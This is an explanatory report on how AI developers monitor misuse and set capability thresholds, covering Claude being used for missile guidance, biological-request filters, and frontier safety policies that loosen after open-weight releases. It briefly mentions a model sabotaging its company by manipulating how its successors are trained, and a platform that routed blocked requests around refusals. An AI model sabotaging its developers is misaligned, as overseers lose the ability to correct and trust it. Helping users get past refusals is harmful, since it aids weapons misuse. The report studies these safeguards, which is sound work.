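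Monitoring can reveal a dangerous project that refusals alone would only hinder. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. This is the use of general research ability that worries people most. Monitoring let Anthropic see the kind of weapons programme that outsiders have usually had to reconstruct from recovered hardware. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it learned with governments and companies. The group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude, so the ban didn't end the project.

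The biological cases show a similar limit. Filters blocked the chikungunya application but passed the orthopoxvirus one. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian. A single request doesn't contain enough context to tell which of these are dangerous. Anthropic points to the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. So even a user's honest description of the work may not reveal its purpose.

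On this evidence, monitoring is better at exposing and disrupting misuse than at preventing it. The chikungunya operator lost its accounts and relay networks, then replaced them. Its users faced a few days of disruption, but Anthropic, rival laboratories and governments learned that the platform existed. No published figures show how often such information has stopped an attack, and Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude has made a biological threat imminent.

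Open weights remove most of this visibility. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations running GLM-5.2 themselves must handle access controls, logging and monitoring. This is a burden for a hospital, but it also means that nobody monitors a criminal group running the model.

A developer can detect misuse only if suspicious users stay on its service, and strict refusals drive some of them away. The platform behind the chikungunya request built its fallback because its scientist customers were unhappy about being blocked. Anthropic proposes strong filters for the most dangerous work and programmes that verify legitimate researchers and give them fuller access. Such programmes would give honest biologists less reason to use a platform like that one, and the people who still used it would be easier to pick out.

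## What capability thresholds still do after open models pass them

Anthropic's filters and vetting programmes follow from capability thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, large developers generally use these thresholds in two stages. A company first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the company asks whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or keep training it. A rival's open-weight model doesn't change what the company's own model can do, but it can change how much risk the company thinks its release would add. Companies' frameworks differ in how far they allow for this.

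### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause for cases in which another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements if it meets four conditions:

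1. It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared. If the rival's model is open-weight, confirming the change is fairly easy and being more protective than the rival requires almost nothing, as explained earlier. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition on overall risk, but OpenAI can't judge whether that condition is met without knowing how many attackers would switch to the open model. The clause also applies only after a release, so an open-weight model that OpenAI expects but that isn't out yet wouldn't count.

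The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

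As an exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The May 2025 version kept this exception, changing only a footnote about which insiders the company's security had to guard against.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped the commitment to keep the absolute risk from Anthropic's models acceptable whatever other developers did. It explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what the company plans to do on its own from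 what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied by listing costly choices the company had made, including its strict biology filters and the delay of Mythos. The company did make those choices, but Calvin's complaint was about what it has promised to do in the future.

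The new policy is firmer than the old one on models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections for these models, including filters and vetted exemptions. It lists this among the things it expects to do regardless of what other companies do, and makes no exception if an open-weight model has passed the same threshold.

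Anthropic can still argue from marginal risk, but if it judges that the industry-wide risk is high and cites rivals as part of its case for going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, what the benefits are, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These conditions mostly govern disclosure and approval, whereas OpenAI's set a minimum for the safeguards themselves.

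An appendix in both version 3 and the July 2026 version contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The last column of the table shows how an open-weight release at that level would affect each promise.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | After an open-weight release at that level |
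|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead is significant | Lapses, because a competitor has such a model |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed | Probably lapses, because an open developer would struggle to make that argument |
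| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Still applies |

One open-weight release could therefore end both promises to delay. In other situations, Anthropic would decide at the time whether to pause. It says it would strongly consider doing so, and since April 2026 its policy has stated explicitly that it may.

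### Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the EU

Meta rates a model as Moderate, High or Critical according to what the model could enable in its planned form of release, so the same model can rate higher as an open release than as a closed one. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If an open-weight model already makes that scenario possible, a new model with the same ability does not uniquely enable it. A rival's release can therefore keep a model below Meta's threshold, whereas under OpenAI's clause the model stays above the threshold and the company reconsiders its safeguards.

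Google DeepMind has a provision for models that are no more capable than ones already public. This would rarely apply to a company's newest model, which is normally more capable than anything the public can download, but it could cover a smaller or older one. Microsoft's 2025 framework also took available open-weight models into account.

As Williams and colleagues noted, the EU's code of practice allows this kind of comparison for security, though less clearly for other safety measures. It exempts a model from the commitment to protect weights against theft if anyone can download the weights of a more capable model. But a closed model could trail an open one overall and still be better at biology, in which case comparing general scores would exempt weights worth stealing.

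### Whether any company has used such a clause

There doesn't seem to be a public case of a developer lowering a safeguard under one of these clauses. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any such adjustment, so the public should know if it uses the clause. Anthropic has to make its comparison with rivals only when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high. In its August 2026 risk report, it judged the catastrophic risk from its July models to be low, and METR agreed after reviewing the section on automated research.

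Companies have reasons to use the clauses in future. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also reports that open models processed more than half of the text handled in August by Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different AI models, up from 13 per cent in April. Vercel's users are ordinary customers, but the shift shows how quickly people will switch when it is easy and cheap.

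### Triggering safeguards on one model

If an open-weight model becomes able to help a novice make a known pathogen, a closed developer's safeguards for an equally capable model lose value at different speeds. Protecting the weights against theft loses most of its value at once, while refusals and monitoring still affect people who stay on the closed service.

Safeguards against the model's own behaviour keep their full value. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, for instance by manipulating how a company trains their successors. An open-weight model released in Beijing doesn't reduce the chance of sabotage inside Anthropic. The protections OpenAI requires while a Critical model is still in development also keep their full value. If a company relaxed everything its threshold had triggered because a rival released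 a model, it would give up protections that were still as useful as before.

### Warning defenders and governments

When a closed model crosses a threshold, defenders learn that the ability will probably be widely available some months later. Toner's adaptation buffer depends on this forecast. Anthropic has tied some defensive work to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. When a model crosses it, the company will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers. The recommendations would be just as useful after an open-weight model had the same ability.

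After the open release, defenders can use the threshold to tell that the danger has arrived, but only if someone runs the same test on open-weight models. AISI and CAISI do this for cyber ability, but there is no equivalent public series for troubleshooting laboratory work.

The warning works only if the threshold stays fixed. Under a test like Meta's, an ability stops counting as soon as another model provides it, so the warning would stop just as the ability reached everyone. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons avoids this by comparing a team using the model with one that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI avoids it by using the tools of 2021 as its comparison. Both companies instead allow for rivals in their rules about what to do once a model has crossed the threshold.

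### Starting joint action

Anthropic originally hoped that reaching a threshold would prompt industry and governments to act together, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports, External Review*. It rewrote its policy in 2026 because they had not. The frameworks did influence legislation, and GovAI says California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act built on them.

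OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* ("OpenAI is ready to give up superintelligence if humanity can't control it") describes the plan. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with evidence that it could monitor its systems' behaviour well enough. The aim is to keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones.

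To prevent misuse, developers have to agree to restrict an ability before a model that has it is released openly. After the release, a criminal could download the model even if every developer restricted the ability. Developers could still coordinate on defences, or on keeping the next level closed. An open release would weaken an agreement about loss of control less, because each poorly controlled system adds its own danger. Either kind of agreement would need to include Moonshot and Z.ai, as would any limit on open releases.

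### Marking the next level

A threshold that open models have passed can still show where the next one should be, as OpenAI's handling of its cyber models illustrates. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised attack work. The same day, it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, to everyone in that tier, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The strictest limits moved up a level as the frontier advanced, although both models were still available only to vetted customers.

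OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines Critical as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Someone who already had a High-level model would still gain a lot from that ability.

If open models can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, limits at Anthropic's higher biology threshold won't prevent that. They may still hold back well-funded teams trying to make novel weapons, which is the threat that threshold is meant to address.

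The higher level also has to be defined before anyone needs it. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. It said thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels, and in its current policy it admits that it can't say in advance, in highly specific detail, which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

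### A threshold for general research ability

No developer has a threshold for research ability across all the sciences. The closest is Anthropic's threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The company currently tests only for AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess. Even so, it has struggled to define the threshold.

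A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI can double the pace of progress, achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in effective computation. Doubling the pace would then mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of this.

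Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version excludes cases where progress is steady but would have been much slower without AI. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had already said that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective judgements than it would like.

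Judgements in November show how hard it is to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. On the 5th, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. On the 9th, Anthropic said it didn't think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had crossed it, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on the 10th Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. All three statements can be true, because the first two concern different models and the third concerns the company as a whole.

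Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

It is also unclear what it would mean for an open-weight model to pass a threshold like this one. Evaluators can download a model and test whether it answers questions about growing a virus. But they can't tell from the model alone how fast a laboratory would progress with it, because that also depends on the laboratory's staff, chips and unpublished methods. The same open model might double the pace of research in one organisation and barely change it in another.

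A threshold for general research ability would therefore need a test that anyone can run on the model itself, such as the share of unseen research tasks it completes or how much it helps trained scientists diagnose failed experiments. OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score for models. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Researchers can measure perplexity on any open-weight model, and it changes smoothly, but it is far from a measure of whether someone can finish an experiment. OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

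Research ability rises gradually, so any fixed threshold would be partly arbitrary. The arbitrariness matters less for a warning than for a restriction. Governments can start preparing when a model scores 48 instead of 50 at little extra cost, but a biologist who loses access because of the same two-point difference has a fair complaint.

### A line that moves with the best open model

Developers could avoid restrictions that achieve nothing by defining the threshold as uplift over the best open-weight model. They would restrict a model's research ability only while it helped people significantly more than any model available for download. The restriction would then burden honest scientists only while it could still keep attackers from getting help they couldn't get from an open model.

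In effect, such a threshold gives every restriction an expiry date. If a closed model leads the best open one by L points on some test, the threshold requires a lead of at least m points, and open models gain g points a month, the restriction lasts

(L − m) / g months

If a closed model has a 15-point lead and open models close the gap by 2 points a month, the lead will shrink to the minimum of 5 in five months. If they gained 4 points a month, it would take two and a half months. The developer can't know the date in advance, because it depends on what other companies publish.

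The main objection is that every open release raises the level of ability that closed developers may offer without limits, as in the ratchet described earlier. A single careless open developer could lift the restriction for the whole industry. Closed developers would also have a commercial reason to welcome that, since it would remove the limits on their own models.

Measuring the lead would be difficult too. Terminal-Bench-Science scores have a standard error of four points, so the standard error of the difference between two models is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, if their errors are independent. Evaluators would need to see a lead of about 11 points to be reasonably sure it was real. Most of the lead in the example above could be noise.

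Uplift trials would measure the right thing but take too long. If 30 per cent of scientists succeeded at a task with the open model and 40 per cent with the closed one, a trial would need over 700 people, half in each group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Hong's laboratory trial had 153. Moonshot alone released at least five open-weight models between January and early November 2026, so the comparison could easily be out of date before the trial ended.

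The open model a threshold is compared against should also depend on whom the threshold is meant to stop. Amateurs can't run the strongest open models themselves, so a threshold meant to stop them should be compared against the best open model that runs on ordinary hardware. It would then stay in place longer than one aimed at governments.

A fixed baseline gets harder to use over time. To compare a model with the AI of 2023, evaluators must imagine or recreate scientists who have only those older tools, but by 2026 most available volunteers will have learned from newer ones. Still, a fixed baseline lets evaluators detect that a dangerous ability has become common, which a baseline set by the best open model doesn't.

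A developer could use both a fixed line and a minimum lead over open models. Suppose the line for research ability is 50 points and the minimum lead is 5. A closed model scores 60 while the best open one scores 45, so the developer warns governments and restricts access. When an open model reaches 56, the lead falls below the minimum and the developer can consider giving biologists fuller access, though it should first check how many dangerous users could run the open model. The warning stays in force because both models are above 50, and monitoring should continue. This arrangement keeps a public record of how far the research ability of open models has risen, though it doesn't stop the rise.
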